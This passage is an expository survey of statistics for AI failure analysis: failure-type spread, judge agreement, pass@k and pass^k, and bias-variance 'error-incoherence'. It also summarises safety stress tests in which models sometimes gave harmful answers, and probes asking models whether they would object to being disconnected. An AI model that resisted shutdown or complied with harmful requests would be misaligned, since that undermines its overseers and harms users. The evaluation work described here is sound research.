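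On longer tasks the assumption looks doubtful. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) took 536 failed runs by teams of web-browsing agents and reran each task three times at temperature zero. A single rerun repeated the original failure 68% of the time, and all three reruns did so in 41% of cases. Fewer than 7% of the tasks succeeded within three reruns, so most of the reruns that did not repeat the failure must have failed differently. A failure counted as repeated only if it matched the original in both its category and its location in the run, and the AI judge comparing them missed a few genuine repeats.

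How well people agree depends heavily on the material. Three annotators who independently applied MAST to 15 runs reached a kappa of 0.88. *Aegis* (2025) reports 0.85 for three experts using the same 14 modes, but the researchers had inserted errors into those runs, and an inserted error is likely to be a clearer example of its type than one that arises by itself. Luan and colleagues' three annotators had only four categories and reached 0.62 on the main one. After a fourth annotator reviewed all the runs, the final set of categories differed from the one the first three had produced in 21% of them.

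An average agreement score can hide a label that judges apply inconsistently. In *Grounded Deliberations Help Multi-Robot Teams Collaborate on High-Stakes Tasks* (2026), two AI judges agreed closely on labels for how information passed between the robots. On "wrong reasoning" they agreed about 80% of the runs, but the kappa was only 0.17. When most runs get the same answer, two judges will agree on most of them even if they disagree on the difficult ones. In *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026), reviewers agreed on 97% of failure-mode labels, with a kappa of 0.53. They were accepting or rejecting labels that somebody else had proposed, and they accepted nearly all of them. People may well accept a label they would not have chosen themselves.

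Measured agreement also depends on when it is measured. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), annotators identified the agent and the step responsible for each failure. Before they discussed their choices, their agreement on a scale similar to kappa was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. Afterwards they were unanimous. The earlier figures are a better guide to what a new annotator would do.

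### Agreeing on the answer but not the reason

Beesetty had native speakers of all eleven languages read 179 of the transcripts to check the AI inspector's labels. The speakers and the inspector agreed almost perfectly on whether an answer was correct (kappa 0.93), but only slightly more than expected by chance on whether a failure was compositional collapse (kappa 0.09). The inspector found collapse in 66% of the failures and the native speakers in 37%.

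People could apply the category fairly consistently, so the problem was with the inspector rather than a vague category. Beesetty had a second native speaker of each language relabel the 142 failures. On the 121 that got a definite label both times, the two sets of human labels agreed with a kappa of 0.66.

The fault lay in the inspector's instructions, which told it to look for parts of the problem that the model had "noticed or invented", while the instructions for people mentioned only noticing. The inspector also had to search every transcript for every type of failure and had no worked example. When Beesetty gave the same AI model the human instructions word for word, its kappa with the second group of native speakers rose from 0.15 to 0.64.

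This is a reason to be cautious about the 0.81 in *Humanity's First Exam*. Beesetty also gave the inspector's original instructions to another AI model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Its agreement with the inspector was 0.35, but its agreement with the native speakers was at most 0.09. Two AI judges can therefore share a misreading, and comparing them with each other will not reveal it.

However, Kelly and colleagues' categories are probably easier to apply. If a model answers five instead of four to a counting question, "miscount" is a natural label, whereas deciding that a model noticed something and then dropped it takes interpretation. Beesetty's results also cover only one category of failure and eight kinds of mathematics problem. I trust the broad division between visual and other errors more than the finer causes, but a few hundred human labels would be better evidence than a third AI judge.

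Beesetty's check found another source of false labels. One problem in the English version describes "13 puppies with spots", but the Bengali and Chinese translations mention only 13 puppies. The correct answer to the English problem is 89%, while the translated text supports 11%. All twelve models got both translated versions wrong, according to the answer key. The inspector attributed 27 of the 32 Bengali and Chinese transcripts in the sample to collapse, but the two groups of native speakers found collapse in only 4 and 8. In most cases the model had correctly solved the problem it was given, and the apparent failure mode came from a mistake in the test.

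### Calculating the spread

Suppose that two models have each produced 40 failures of four types. One model's failures split 36, 2, 1 and 1 between the types, and the other's split 10, 10, 10 and 10. Counting the types does not distinguish the models, since both have four. *Entropy* does, because it takes account of how common each type is. If M is the failure type and p_i is the share of failures that belong to type i, the entropy is

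H(M) = −Σ p_i ln p_i

The exponential of the entropy, e^H, is the *effective number of types*, meaning the number of equally common types that would have the same entropy. The even split has an effective number of 4. The uneven split, with H = 0.43, has an effective number of about 1.5.

A simpler measure is the *match probability*, the chance that two randomly drawn failures from the mix are of the same type. It equals Σ p_i², which is 0.81 for the uneven split and 0.25 for the even one.

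These formulas are standard measures of diversity, which ecologists use to describe how evenly the animals in a habitat divide into species. But researchers who study AI failures have no agreed measure of spread, and another measure could rank the same models differently.

| How 40 failures split | Effective number of types | Match probability |
|---|---|---|
| All of one type | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 36, 2, 1, 1 | 1.5 | 0.81 |
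| 20, 20 | 2.0 | 0.50 |
| 10, 10, 10, 10 | 4.0 | 0.25 |
| 20 of one type and 20 one-off failures | 8.9 | 0.26 |

In the last row, half the failures are of one type and every other failure is a type of its own. The match probability is almost the same as for four equal types, because one-off failures hardly affect it, but the effective number is more than twice as large. The effective number is the more useful measure for a company worried about unforeseen failures, while one deciding whether a single check is worth building needs only the share of the largest type.

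The 536 failures in Luan and colleagues' study are spread fairly evenly across four categories. The most common, carrying on despite an unresolved error, was the main category for 203 failures, and the other three were the main categories for 139, 125 and 69. The effective number of categories is about 3.8 out of a possible 4.

The effective number also shows how much the measured spread depends on how finely failures are sorted. In Kelly and colleagues' four-way sorting, where nearly all the failures were wrong answers, it is only 1.3. For the same models and answers, it rises to 1.8 when the wrong answers are divided into visual and other errors, and to 3.9 when the visual errors are further divided into misjudged positions, miscounts and the rest.

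*The Architecture of Errors* (2026) explains why there is no correct level of detail. The paper treats the categories that researchers choose as a rough guide to the underlying failure modes, which nobody can observe directly. It also notes that one remedy usually deals with several categories. This suggests that a company can treat two failures as the same type if the same check would catch both. If the company compares the total with the sum of the lines, a dropped digit and a swapped digit are one type, but a wrong currency is another.

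The effective number can also stay much the same when the most common type of failure changes. Under one order of tests, the failures in Beesetty's data were about 76% collapse and 15% drift. Under another, they were about 26% collapse and 65% drift. Other types made up 9% in both cases. The effective numbers are 2.0 and 2.3, so someone who reported only the spread would miss the change.

### Whether the prompt predicts the type

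None of these measures takes account of which prompts the failures came from. Imagine two models that each fail 20 times on each of four invoices:

| Invoice | Predictable model | Unpredictable model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 misread dates | 5 of each type |
| B | 20 dropped digits | 5 of each type |
| C | 20 wrong currencies | 5 of each type |
| D | 20 wrong addresses | 5 of each type |

The two models have the same mix of failures, 20 of each type and 80 in all. Knowing which invoice a failure occurred on is enough to tell its type for the predictable model, but doesn't help at all for the unpredictable one.

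A standard identity separates the two cases. If X is the prompt, then

H(M) = H(M|X) + I(M;X)

H(M|X) is the entropy within a prompt, averaged over the prompts and weighted by each one's share of the failures. I(M;X), the *mutual information*, is how much knowing the prompt reduces uncertainty about the failure type. Both models have a total entropy of ln 4, or about 1.39. The predictable model has no entropy within a prompt, so all 1.39 is mutual information. The unpredictable model has 1.39 within each prompt and no mutual information.

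Taking exponentials turns the sum into a product, which is easier to interpret. The predictable model's four effective types become 1 × 4, meaning one type within each prompt and four distinguishable groups of prompts. The unpredictable model's become 4 × 1. A model with two equally common failure types on invoices A and B, and two other equally common types on C and D, would have 2 × 2.

In real use, the company rarely receives the same invoice twice, so knowing that invoice A produces misread dates helps little. The company can instead let X be something it knows in advance, such as the supplier or the file format. If the supplier predicts the type of failure nearly as well as the exact invoice does, the company can send each supplier's invoices to a check for the type of failure they are likely to produce.

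The identity covers only runs that have already failed. The model that occasionally leaves out an invoice's last line has an entropy of zero because all its failures are of one type, but that does not show which invoices it will fail on. The company has to include the successful runs to measure that too.

Measuring the entropy within a prompt also requires several labelled failures on that prompt. With only one, the entropy is always zero, so every model appears perfectly predictable. Copying one label to all the wrong answers on a prompt, as Kelly and colleagues did, has the same effect. Two failures per prompt are better but still too few, because they would give the unpredictable model an average effective number of about 1.7 within each prompt, when the true number is 4.

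The match probability works better with so little data. The company can take every pair of failures on the same prompt and calculate what fraction match. All of the predictable model's pairs will match, and on average a quarter of the unpredictable model's will, whether there are two failures per prompt or 20.

### Small samples, wrong labels and unrepresentative inputs

The more accurate the model, the more runs all of this takes. At a failure rate of 2%, it takes about 2,000 runs to collect 40 failures, which are still too few for a precise estimate. If a model's true shares are 90%, 5%, 2.5% and 2.5%, the largest type could easily account for anything from 32 to 40 of them by chance, and the effective number would vary between about 2 and 1. To have a 95% chance of seeing a particular one of the two rarest types at least once, the company would need about 120 failures, or about 6,000 runs.

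Small samples also make failures look less varied than they are. The model with 20 equally common types would score only about 15 in an average sample of 40 failures, partly because two or three of the types would be missing. A model with fewer failures in the sample will therefore tend to look more consistent even if it is not. Drawing the same number of failures from an accurate model and a less accurate one makes the comparison fairer.

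Repeated failures on one prompt provide less evidence about the overall mix of failure types than the same number of failures spread across different prompts. GPT-6.2 Astra, the most reliable model in Kelly and colleagues' evaluation, failed on about 73 of its 3,264 runs, but nearly all of those failures came from about a dozen prompts. For estimating the mix, they are closer to a dozen failures than 73. Runs are therefore better spent on many different prompts when the aim is to estimate the mix, but testing whether the prompt predicts the failure type requires running the same prompts repeatedly.

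Labelling errors distort the measured spread even when the sample is large. Suppose all of a model's failures are of one type, but the labeller gets 15% of them wrong and spreads the mistakes evenly over three other types. The measured shares are then 85%, 5%, 5% and 5%, and the measured effective number is 1.8 instead of 1. If another model has four equally common types, the same labelling errors cancel out and its effective number stays at 4. The measured effective numbers therefore differ by a factor of only 2.2, although the true ones differ by a factor of four.

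The same labeling errors make prompts look less informative about how a model will fail. The predictable model fails in exactly one way on each invoice, but if 15% of the labels were wrong, it would appear to have 1.8 failure types per invoice.

Researchers sometimes trust failure labels to show the overall mix of failure types even when the labels are too unreliable for single runs. *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (2026) used fixed rules to sort failures into seven types and had three AI models independently label 150 of them. For five of the types, the rules matched the models' majority label 77% of the time. The models never chose the other two types, which depended on information they did not have. The paper therefore uses the labels to compare overall distributions and not to interpret individual runs. This is reasonable if the labeling errors roughly cancel out, but they often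 do not in a measure of spread.

A labeller who puts every doubtful case in the most familiar category will make the failures look more uniform than they are.

Finally, the mix of failure types depends on the inputs. Suppose a model misreads the amount on 10% of handwritten invoices and gets the currency wrong on 10% of foreign ones. A test with 100 of each will produce about ten failures of each type, so the effective number is 2. If a company using the model receives 190 handwritten invoices for every 10 foreign ones, it will see 19 misread amounts for every wrong currency, and the effective number will fall to 1.2 even though the model is no more consistent than before.

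This also limits how far the 73% in *Humanity's First Exam* applies to ordinary use. Kelly and colleagues chose prompts that had already made at least one model fail, and 58% of the prompts included an image. A company that sends only text to its model would not see errors in reading images.

The system's design matters in a similar way. *Ask Your Advisor* notes that several of the MAST modes can occur only if agents communicate, so a single agent cannot, for example, ignore another agent's advice. Its failures may look less varied than a multi-agent system's simply because fewer of the modes can apply to it.

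A company can correct for differences between its test inputs and the inputs it receives if it has tested enough of each kind. For example, it can measure how often each type of failure occurs on handwritten invoices and on foreign ones, multiply those rates by the number of each it receives, and calculate the spread from the results. This doesn't work for any kind of invoice missing from the test.

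## Repeated runs of the same prompt

Most test scores come from running each prompt once. Suppose two models each score 80% on such a test. One always fails the same fifth of the prompts and passes the rest, while the other has a 20% chance of failing any prompt each time it is run. Running each prompt once can't distinguish them, even with thousands of prompts, because both models will fail about a fifth of any random selection.

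A second run separates them. The first model fails twice on 20% of the prompts, and the second on only 4%. If q is a prompt's own failure rate, the share of prompts that fail both times is the average of q², and

average of q² = (average of q)² + variance of q

Running each prompt twice instead of once makes it possible to estimate the variance of q as well as its average. The variance is 0.16 for the first model and zero for the second.

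Classifying individual prompts takes more runs. A prompt that fails 2% of the time has a 94% chance of passing three runs in a row and a 13% chance of passing 100.

### pass@k and pass^k

Researchers usually summarise repeated runs with one of two scores. *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, which suits tasks where somebody can check several attempts and keep a good one, such as writing code that has automatic tests. *pass^k* is the chance that all k runs succeed, which suits tasks where every attempt counts, such as answering customers.

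To estimate either, a tester runs a prompt n times and counts the successes, c. Then

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and is zero if b is larger than a. The model's score is the average over all prompts.

Suppose a model gets a prompt right on five runs out of six. Its pass@1 is 5/6, or 0.83. The six runs contain 15 possible sets of four. Every set includes at least one success, so pass@4 is 1. Only five sets exclude the failed run, so pass^4 is 5/15, or 0.33.

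Raising 5/6 to the fourth power instead gives 0.48, but estimates made this way are too high on average. An observed success rate is sometimes above the true one and sometimes below it, and an overshoot raises the fourth power more than an equal undershoot lowers it. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) shows that the matching shortcut for pass@k is too low on average.

The formulas give estimates that are right on average but imprecise for any single prompt. With six runs, the estimate of pass^4 can only be 1, 0.33, 0.07 or 0, and a pass@4 estimate of 1 doesn't mean that the model could never fail four times in a row. In the formulas, n must be the number of independent runs. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticises using the number of tests applied to one program instead. A program that passes nine of its ten tests counts as one failed run, not nine successes and one failure.

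The two models that both scored 80% look very different on these measures:

| Runs (k) | Same fifth always fails: pass@k | Same fifth always fails: pass^k | Every prompt fails 20% of the time: pass@k | Every prompt fails 20% of the time: pass^k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 80% | 80% | 96% | 64% |
| 4 | 80% | 80% | 99.8% | 41% |
| 8 | 80% | 80% | almost 100% | 17% |

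*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on all k runs of the same task, averaged over tasks. The benchmark tests agents on customer service for a shop and an airline, and an agent passes if it leaves the company's database in the right state and tells the customer what they need to know. GPT-4o, the best model tested, succeeded on about 61% of single runs of the shop tasks, but its pass^8 was a little under 25%. If it had had the same 61% chance of success on every task, its pass^8 would have been about 2% (0.61^8). If it had always passed or always failed each task, its pass^8 would have been 61%. The model evidently succeeded reliably on some tasks and inconsistently on many others.

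The agent ran at temperature 0, but another model played the customer at temperature 1, so the agent received differently worded messages in each run. The runs were therefore not quite resamples of the same prompt, and some of the drop in pass^8 may reflect sensitivity to wording.

Yao and colleagues also used repetition to find mistakes in their own test. They ran each shop task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and checked the instructions for every task that the model rarely or never passed. Consistent failures are worth checking this way because they can come from a wrong answer key as well as from a weak model.

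### How much the extra runs add

In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models 99 recent programming problems, with two versions of the prompt and five runs of each. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems.

The *intraclass correlation*, ρ, measures this tendency. It is the share of the variation in passes and failures that comes from differences between prompts:

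ρ = variance between prompts / (variance between prompts + average variance within a prompt)

It equals 1 for the model that always fails the same fifth of the prompts and 0 for the one that fails every prompt equally often. For estimating a model's overall failure rate, k runs of one prompt are worth as much as

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

single runs of different prompts. The median ρ in the programming test was 0.74, so five runs of one problem were worth about 1.3 problems. Even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the margin of error on the median model's score by only 14%. Zhou and colleagues therefore recommend two or three runs per problem, which is enough to estimate how far failures repeat, and spending the rest of the budget on new problems.

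Treating all 495 runs of a model as independent, when they repeat the same 99 problems, gave the wrong margin of error. The margin was about half as wide as it should have been for predicting performance on new problems, and about twice as wide as necessary for estimating performance on the same 99. With correct margins for new problems, 12 of the 15 pairs of adjacent models in the ranking were too close to separate.

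The value of ρ depends on the test. Zhou and colleagues used a fairly low temperature, 0.3, and few of the problems were of medium difficulty for the models. Both factors tend to make results more consistent across runs.

But Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, found similar values at temperature 0.7. They had seven open models judge whether a proposed answer matched a reference answer, ten times for each item. On their main set of items, ρ was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten judgments were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. Since the formula above can never exceed 1/ρ, no number of repeated judgments on an item would have been worth more than two independent ones. They also tried a standard statistical method that treats repeated judgments of items with the same true label as independent. Its 95% intervals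 for how often the models accepted wrong answers missed the true rate in all 42 settings.

### Stress-testing safety prompts

Safety tests often run each prompt only once or a few times, but a model that refuses a dangerous request on one run may comply on the next. Broadwater (2026) repeated identical safety prompts up to 100 times in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*. The approach comes from electronics, where engineers run components at high temperature or voltage to expose weaknesses sooner.

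Broadwater tested four models on 90 prompts from 18 risk categories, such as fraud and weapons. Each model answered every prompt 100 times at temperature zero, 50 times at 0.5 and 20 times at 0.8. GPT-4o mini labelled the responses, and anything except a safe, coherent response counted as a failure. For two of the models, the 9,000 responses at temperature zero divided as follows:

| Label | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS-20B |
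|---|---|---|
| Safe and coherent | 80.5% | 92.2% |
| No explicit refusal | 14.1% | 0.5% |
| Harmful | 5.4% | 1.3% |
| Gibberish | 0.0% | 6.1% |

Gemma failed 2.5 times as often as GPT-OSS overall, but about 11 times as often if gibberish doesn't count as a safety failure. Gemma's largest category of failures also depends on a strict rule. Responses that steered away from a harmful request without explicitly refusing it counted as failures, even if they gave no dangerous information.

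GPT-OSS's failure rate fell from about 8% at temperature zero to about 3% at 0.8, while the other three models' rates changed little.

Broadwater treats each run as an independent trial and calls this a "practical approximation", but doesn't test it. Broadwater's shorter account of the work, *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), gives enough detail for a partial check. When each prompt ran three times, one model failed 31.9% of its runs. If every run had had the same independent chance of failing, about 32% of the prompts would have passed all three, but about two-thirds did. To produce an average of 31.9%, the remaining third must have failed on nearly every run, so almost all of this model's failures recurred when the same prompt was run again.

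Runs pooled across different prompts are therefore far from independent. Broadwater's method mostly avoids this problem by giving each prompt its own failure probability and resampling whole prompts to calculate margins of error. These figures can't show whether runs of the same prompt are independent of each other. A shared cause, such as a server fault, could still make several runs fail together. One way to test this would be to spread the runs over several days and check whether runs from the same hour agree more often than runs from different days.

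Broadwater also converts the failure rates into expected failures per 100,000 queries, or about 19,500 for Gemma and 7,800 for GPT-OSS. These estimates assume that users send the same mix of prompts as the test, but not that runs are independent.

The paper mainly argues that testing with few runs hides differences between models. In a test with three runs per prompt, Gemma and GPT-OSS had nearly equal scores of 0.978 and 0.989. A safe response scored 1, a missing refusal 0.5 and anything worse 0. Applying the same scoring to the labels from the 100-run test gives about 0.88 and 0.92. Extra runs make an average more precise but don't systematically lower it, and the drop between the tests is too large to be chance. Something else must have differed between them, so this comparison is weak evidence for running each prompt 100 times.

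For all four models, the share of prompts with no observed failure was lower with 100 runs than with three, because more runs give a rare failure more chances to appear. More runs are therefore useful if one harmful answer is enough to cause damage.

### The same wrong answer every time

Pass and fail counts don't show whether a model gives the same wrong answer each time it fails a prompt. If its wrong answers differ, as they did for the model that misread blurred scans, a user who repeats the prompt can at least see that something is wrong.

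Comparing repeated samples does not reveal the self-consistent errors that Tan and colleagues studied, because all 15 further samples repeat the wrong answer. They generated the original answer at temperature zero and the further samples at temperature 0.5. They treated two answers as having the same meaning if a language-comparison program found that each implied the other. If even one sample differed in meaning from the original answer, they classified the error as inconsistent.

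The study counted self-consistent and inconsistent errors in nine models, five from the Qwen2.5 family (3 to 72 billion parameters) and four from the Llama 3 family (1 to 70 billion). The questions came from SciQ (science) and TriviaQA (general knowledge). Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but their number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly, so self-consistent errors made up a larger share of their mistakes.

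Models of different sizes may repeat mistakes on about the same number of questions, but the questions may differ. A larger model may correct some of the smaller model's repeated mistakes and consistently give one wrong answer to questions where the smaller model's answers varied.

Tan and colleagues then tested four kinds of error detector on four models. They measured performance by the chance that a detector rates a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random correct one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on the science questions:

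| What the detector uses | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| The probability the model gave its own words | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| The model's opinion on whether its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Disagreement between samples | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| A classifier trained on the model's internal states | 0.92 | 0.79 |

All four detection methods did worse on self-consistent errors. Checking for disagreement between samples did worst, because the samples almost always agree on these errors. Correct answers occasionally vary between samples, so a self-consistent error can look more reliable than a correct answer.

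The best remedy in the study was to add a second classifier, trained on the internal states of a different model as it read the answer. Combining the two classifiers raised the score on self-consistent errors from 0.79 to 0.87. Tan and colleagues tried this because different models seldom shared such errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error.

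The models in that study date from 2024, and most of them did not reason at length before answering. Althoubi's comparison of two Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off suggests that the problem has grown since. Their reasoning can be switched on or off without changing the model, so differences in size or training can't explain the results. On one set of mathematics problems, the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem matched rose from 30% to 49% when the larger model reasoned.

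Reasoning also let the models solve many of the problems, so the ones they still got wrong might have been those that tend to produce the same wrong answer each time. Althoubi checked this by keeping only problems that a model got wrong at least twice with reasoning on and at least twice with it off. In all nine comparisons that had enough problems, wrong answers still matched more often with reasoning on.

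### Whether agreement means the answer is right

Many systems treat agreement between samples as a measure of confidence. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested this practice with 265,000 samples collected by 53 participants in a graduate computing course. The participants wrote their own prompts and ran each question 50 times on models from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family. Agreement weakly predicted whether the majority answer was right, with rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.59 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one).

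The full-sized GPT-4.1 was the most consistent model, but accepting only its high-agreement answers lowered the error rate the least. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, at least 80% of its samples agreed in 77% of cases. The majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases, compared with 52% of all its cases.

On 28% of the questions, every participant who tried GPT-4.1 got a confidently wrong result: at least 80% of the samples agreed, and no more than 30% were correct. These errors persisted across different prompts and repeated samples. Ding notes that a few may come from mistakes in the answer key.

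Some of the agreement came from the order of the options. On 48 questions, Ding shuffled the options twice and ran each order 50 times. GPT-4.1 kept the same majority answer in all three orders on only 56% of the questions, and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini on 35%. Repeating the same prompt can therefore make an answer look more stable than it is.

Ding's results are also less encouraging about using a second model as a check. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong on 15 of the shared questions, and they chose the same wrong option on ten of those. About five matches would be expected by chance, given how often each model picks each letter. Matches are more likely with only three wrong options than with Tan and colleagues' open-ended questions, and 15 questions is a small sample.

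Agreement worked much better in some other tests. Althoubi scored it on the same scale as Tan and colleagues' detectors. For the two Qwen3 models, it scored between 0.92 and 0.96 on 500 mathematics problems, and between about 0.8 and 0.9 on the other four sets of questions. But for Gemma 3 12B, it scored only about 0.6 on GPQA Diamond. Althoubi estimates that about half of that model's correct answers there were lucky guesses, which no signal from the model's output can distinguish from knowledge.

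Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, tested two newer models, GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 800 finance questions. They compared the answers to each original question with the answers to three variants, which mostly changed the wording or layout instead of repeating the question exactly. Of the wrong answers, 60% were highly consistent, and in 78% of those cases the model gave the same wrong answer to every variant.

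About 90% of all the answers had high consistency, so if consistency were unrelated to accuracy, about 90% of the errors would have been among them, rather than 60%. By Zhang and colleagues' counts, consistent answers were wrong about 6% of the time and the rest about 34%. A company that had a person review only the inconsistent answers would catch 40% of the errors by reviewing about 10% of the answers, but would miss the other 60% of the errors. Before relying on consistency in a new field, Zhang and colleagues recommend measuring the share of errors it misses on a small set of questions with known answers.

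Agreement among samples can show when to stop sampling, even where it is a poor guide to correctness. Ding simulated a rule that stopped once the samples had reached a consensus. The rule used about 20 samples per question instead of 50, without making the majority answer wrong more often.

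## Dividing error into bias and variance

Statisticians separate repeated mistakes from scattered ones by dividing error into *bias* and *variance*. A bathroom scale that always reads 2 kg too high has bias, while one that reads 2 kg too high half the time and 2 kg too low the other half has variance. Both scales have an average squared error of 4 kg², but averaging many readings corrects only the second scale's error.

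Machine-learning researchers usually apply this idea to training. They train a model several times, perhaps on different data, and compare the resulting models. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele and colleagues apply it to a single finished model. The model stays fixed, and the averages run over the random draws in sampling and the choice of worked examples that precede the question in the prompt. They define *error-incoherence* as the fraction of the error that comes from variance:

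error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

The share of error due to variance is 0 if the model makes the same error on every run, and 1 if all the error comes from differences between runs.

### A four-option question

Suppose that the correct answer to a multiple-choice question is A. Write it as the list y = (1, 0, 0, 0), and write each of the model's answers, f, in the same way, so that an answer of C is (0, 0, 1, 0). If f̂ is the average of the model's answers, then

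average of |f − y|² = |f̂ − y|² + average of |f − f̂|²

where |·|² is the sum of the squared differences between two lists. The left side is the total error. On the right, |f̂ − y|² is the squared bias and the remaining term is the variance.

Suppose two models each get a four-option question right 40% of the time. The first, the scattered model, picks each of the three wrong options 20% of the time, so its average answer is (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2). Its squared bias is 0.6² + 3 × 0.2² = 0.48, and its variance is 0.72. The second, the repeating model, always picks B when it is wrong, so its average answer is (0.4, 0.6, 0, 0). Its squared bias is 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72, and its variance is 0.48. Total error is 1.2 for both, but error-incoherence, the share of error due to variance, is 0.6 for the scattered model and 0.4 for the repeating one.

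The repeating model has only one failure type, yet it scores well above zero because its runs alternate between that failure and the correct answer. Error-incoherence is therefore not a measure of how widely failures spread across types. Other mixes of answers make the difference clearer:

| Answers to the question | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% right, the rest spread over three wrong options | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
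| 40% right, the rest all on one wrong option | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| 90% right, the rest all on one wrong option | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| Never right, spread over three wrong options | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Never right, always the same wrong option | 2.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A model that nearly always answers correctly but has one recurring mistake gets the highest score in the table, while a model that picks a wrong option at random every time gets 0.33.

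When each answer is a single option, the squared-error formula simplifies to

error-incoherence = 1 − (a + b) / 2

where a is the chance that, after a failed run, another run of the same question also fails, and b is the chance that it gives the same wrong answer. For the scattered model, a is 0.6 and b is 0.2. For the repeating model, both are 0.6. *Self-consistent errors* raise both numbers and so lower the score. *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026) reports that when a model's majority answer is wrong, its wrong samples tend to concentrate on one option, which brings b closer to a.

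Hägele and colleagues describe the ratio as separating the type of error from the error rate. It does so only partly, because the ratio itself depends on how often the model fails. If the scattered and repeating models improved until each was wrong 10% of the time, their ratios would be 0.93 and 0.90, which are almost the same.

To score a whole test, Hägele and colleagues add up the variance over all the questions and divide it by the total error. A model that always gives the same wrong answers to the same fifth of the questions scores 0. A model with a 20% chance of giving one particular wrong answer to every question scores 0.8. Mistakes in the answer key usually add to the bias.

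### The logarithmic version

Most of the published results use logarithms instead of squares. The error is then the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct answer, and it divides as

error = D(y‖f̄) + average of D(f̄‖f)

D is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The first term corresponds to squared bias, and the second is the variance. f̄ is a geometric average, calculated by averaging the logarithms of the probabilities and rescaling the result so that the probabilities add up to 1.

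This version gives odd results when a model names one option and gives no probabilities. The named option then gets a probability of one and the others get zero. The logarithm of zero is infinite, so the software replaces each zero with about 10⁻¹². In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) show that the geometric average then puts nearly all the probability on the most common answer, even if that answer leads by a single vote. If that answer is correct, the bias is close to zero and nearly all the error counts as variance.

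They ran the original code on invented answers. A model that was right in eight of nine samples scored 1.000, the maximum, while a model that gave the same wrong answer in eight of nine scored 0.125. By their approximate formulas, the scattered model would score about 1.0 and the repeating model about 0.67.

Using squares instead of logarithms gives a similar result for the invented answers, 0.89 and 0.11, so the logarithms exaggerate a property that the ratio already has. The problem was also less severe for the leading models in the study because they gave a probability for every option. Hägele and colleagues found the same general trends in these models both when they used squares and when the models named a single option.

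### Longer reasoning

Hägele and colleagues ran their tests in the summer of 2025, mainly on Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 family. On GPQA, a set of science questions, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, they sampled three answers to each question with each of ten sets of worked examples, for 30 answers in total. An answer that changed with the examples therefore added to the variance, even if it stayed the same across the three samples for each set.

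They also ran the 500 software-repair tasks of SWE-bench Verified 30 times, allowing up to 250 messages and an hour per task. They scored each task's several automatic tests separately. If a test passes on 80% of runs, its error is 0.2, of which 0.04 is squared bias and 0.16 is variance. Two runs that fail the same test count as the same failure, even if their bugs differ.

Finally, they asked the models safety questions, such as whether they would object to being disconnected, and collected at least 30 answers to each. On one question, which they chose because its variance was among the highest, Claude Sonnet 4 switched between the two options on almost every sample.

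In all of these tests, error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions. On GPQA, both bias and variance were larger for questions that took longer reasoning, but variance grew faster. Human difficulty ratings did not predict how long the models reasoned, but different models tended to reason longest on the same questions, and their accuracy fell as reasoning got longer.

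More mistakes alone do not raise the ratio, though a reader on the forum LessWrong called this result obvious because models make more mistakes on harder tasks. If the repeating model went from 10% wrong to 60% wrong, its error-incoherence would fall from 0.90 to 0.40. The ratio rises when a model is wrong on some runs and right on others, and hard questions may have more of these mixed results than the few easy questions that a model gets wrong.

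To control for difficulty, Hägele and colleagues split the answers to each question at the median length. The longer answers were about as accurate as the shorter ones but had much higher error-incoherence. This is good evidence that an unusually long answer to a question is a warning sign of incoherence.

It is weaker evidence that long reasoning makes a model erratic. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, also on LessWrong, suggests that a short argument may plausibly lead to only one or two of the options, while a long one could lead to any of them. The difference would then come from the question rather than the model.

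The experiment with reasoning budgets, which control how much reasoning a model may do, is also evidence against a simple causal link between reasoning length and error-incoherence. On GPQA, larger budgets improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. If length alone caused error-incoherence, larger budgets should have increased it. Hägele and colleagues think that the extra room lets models backtrack and correct themselves. They looked for signs of this by counting how often Qwen3 wrote "Wait" in its reasoning, but found no clear pattern on GPQA. On MMLU, more frequent use of the word was associated with higher error-incoherence. The researchers also suggest that variance builds up in long runs because errors lead to further errors unless corrected.

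### Averaging several answers

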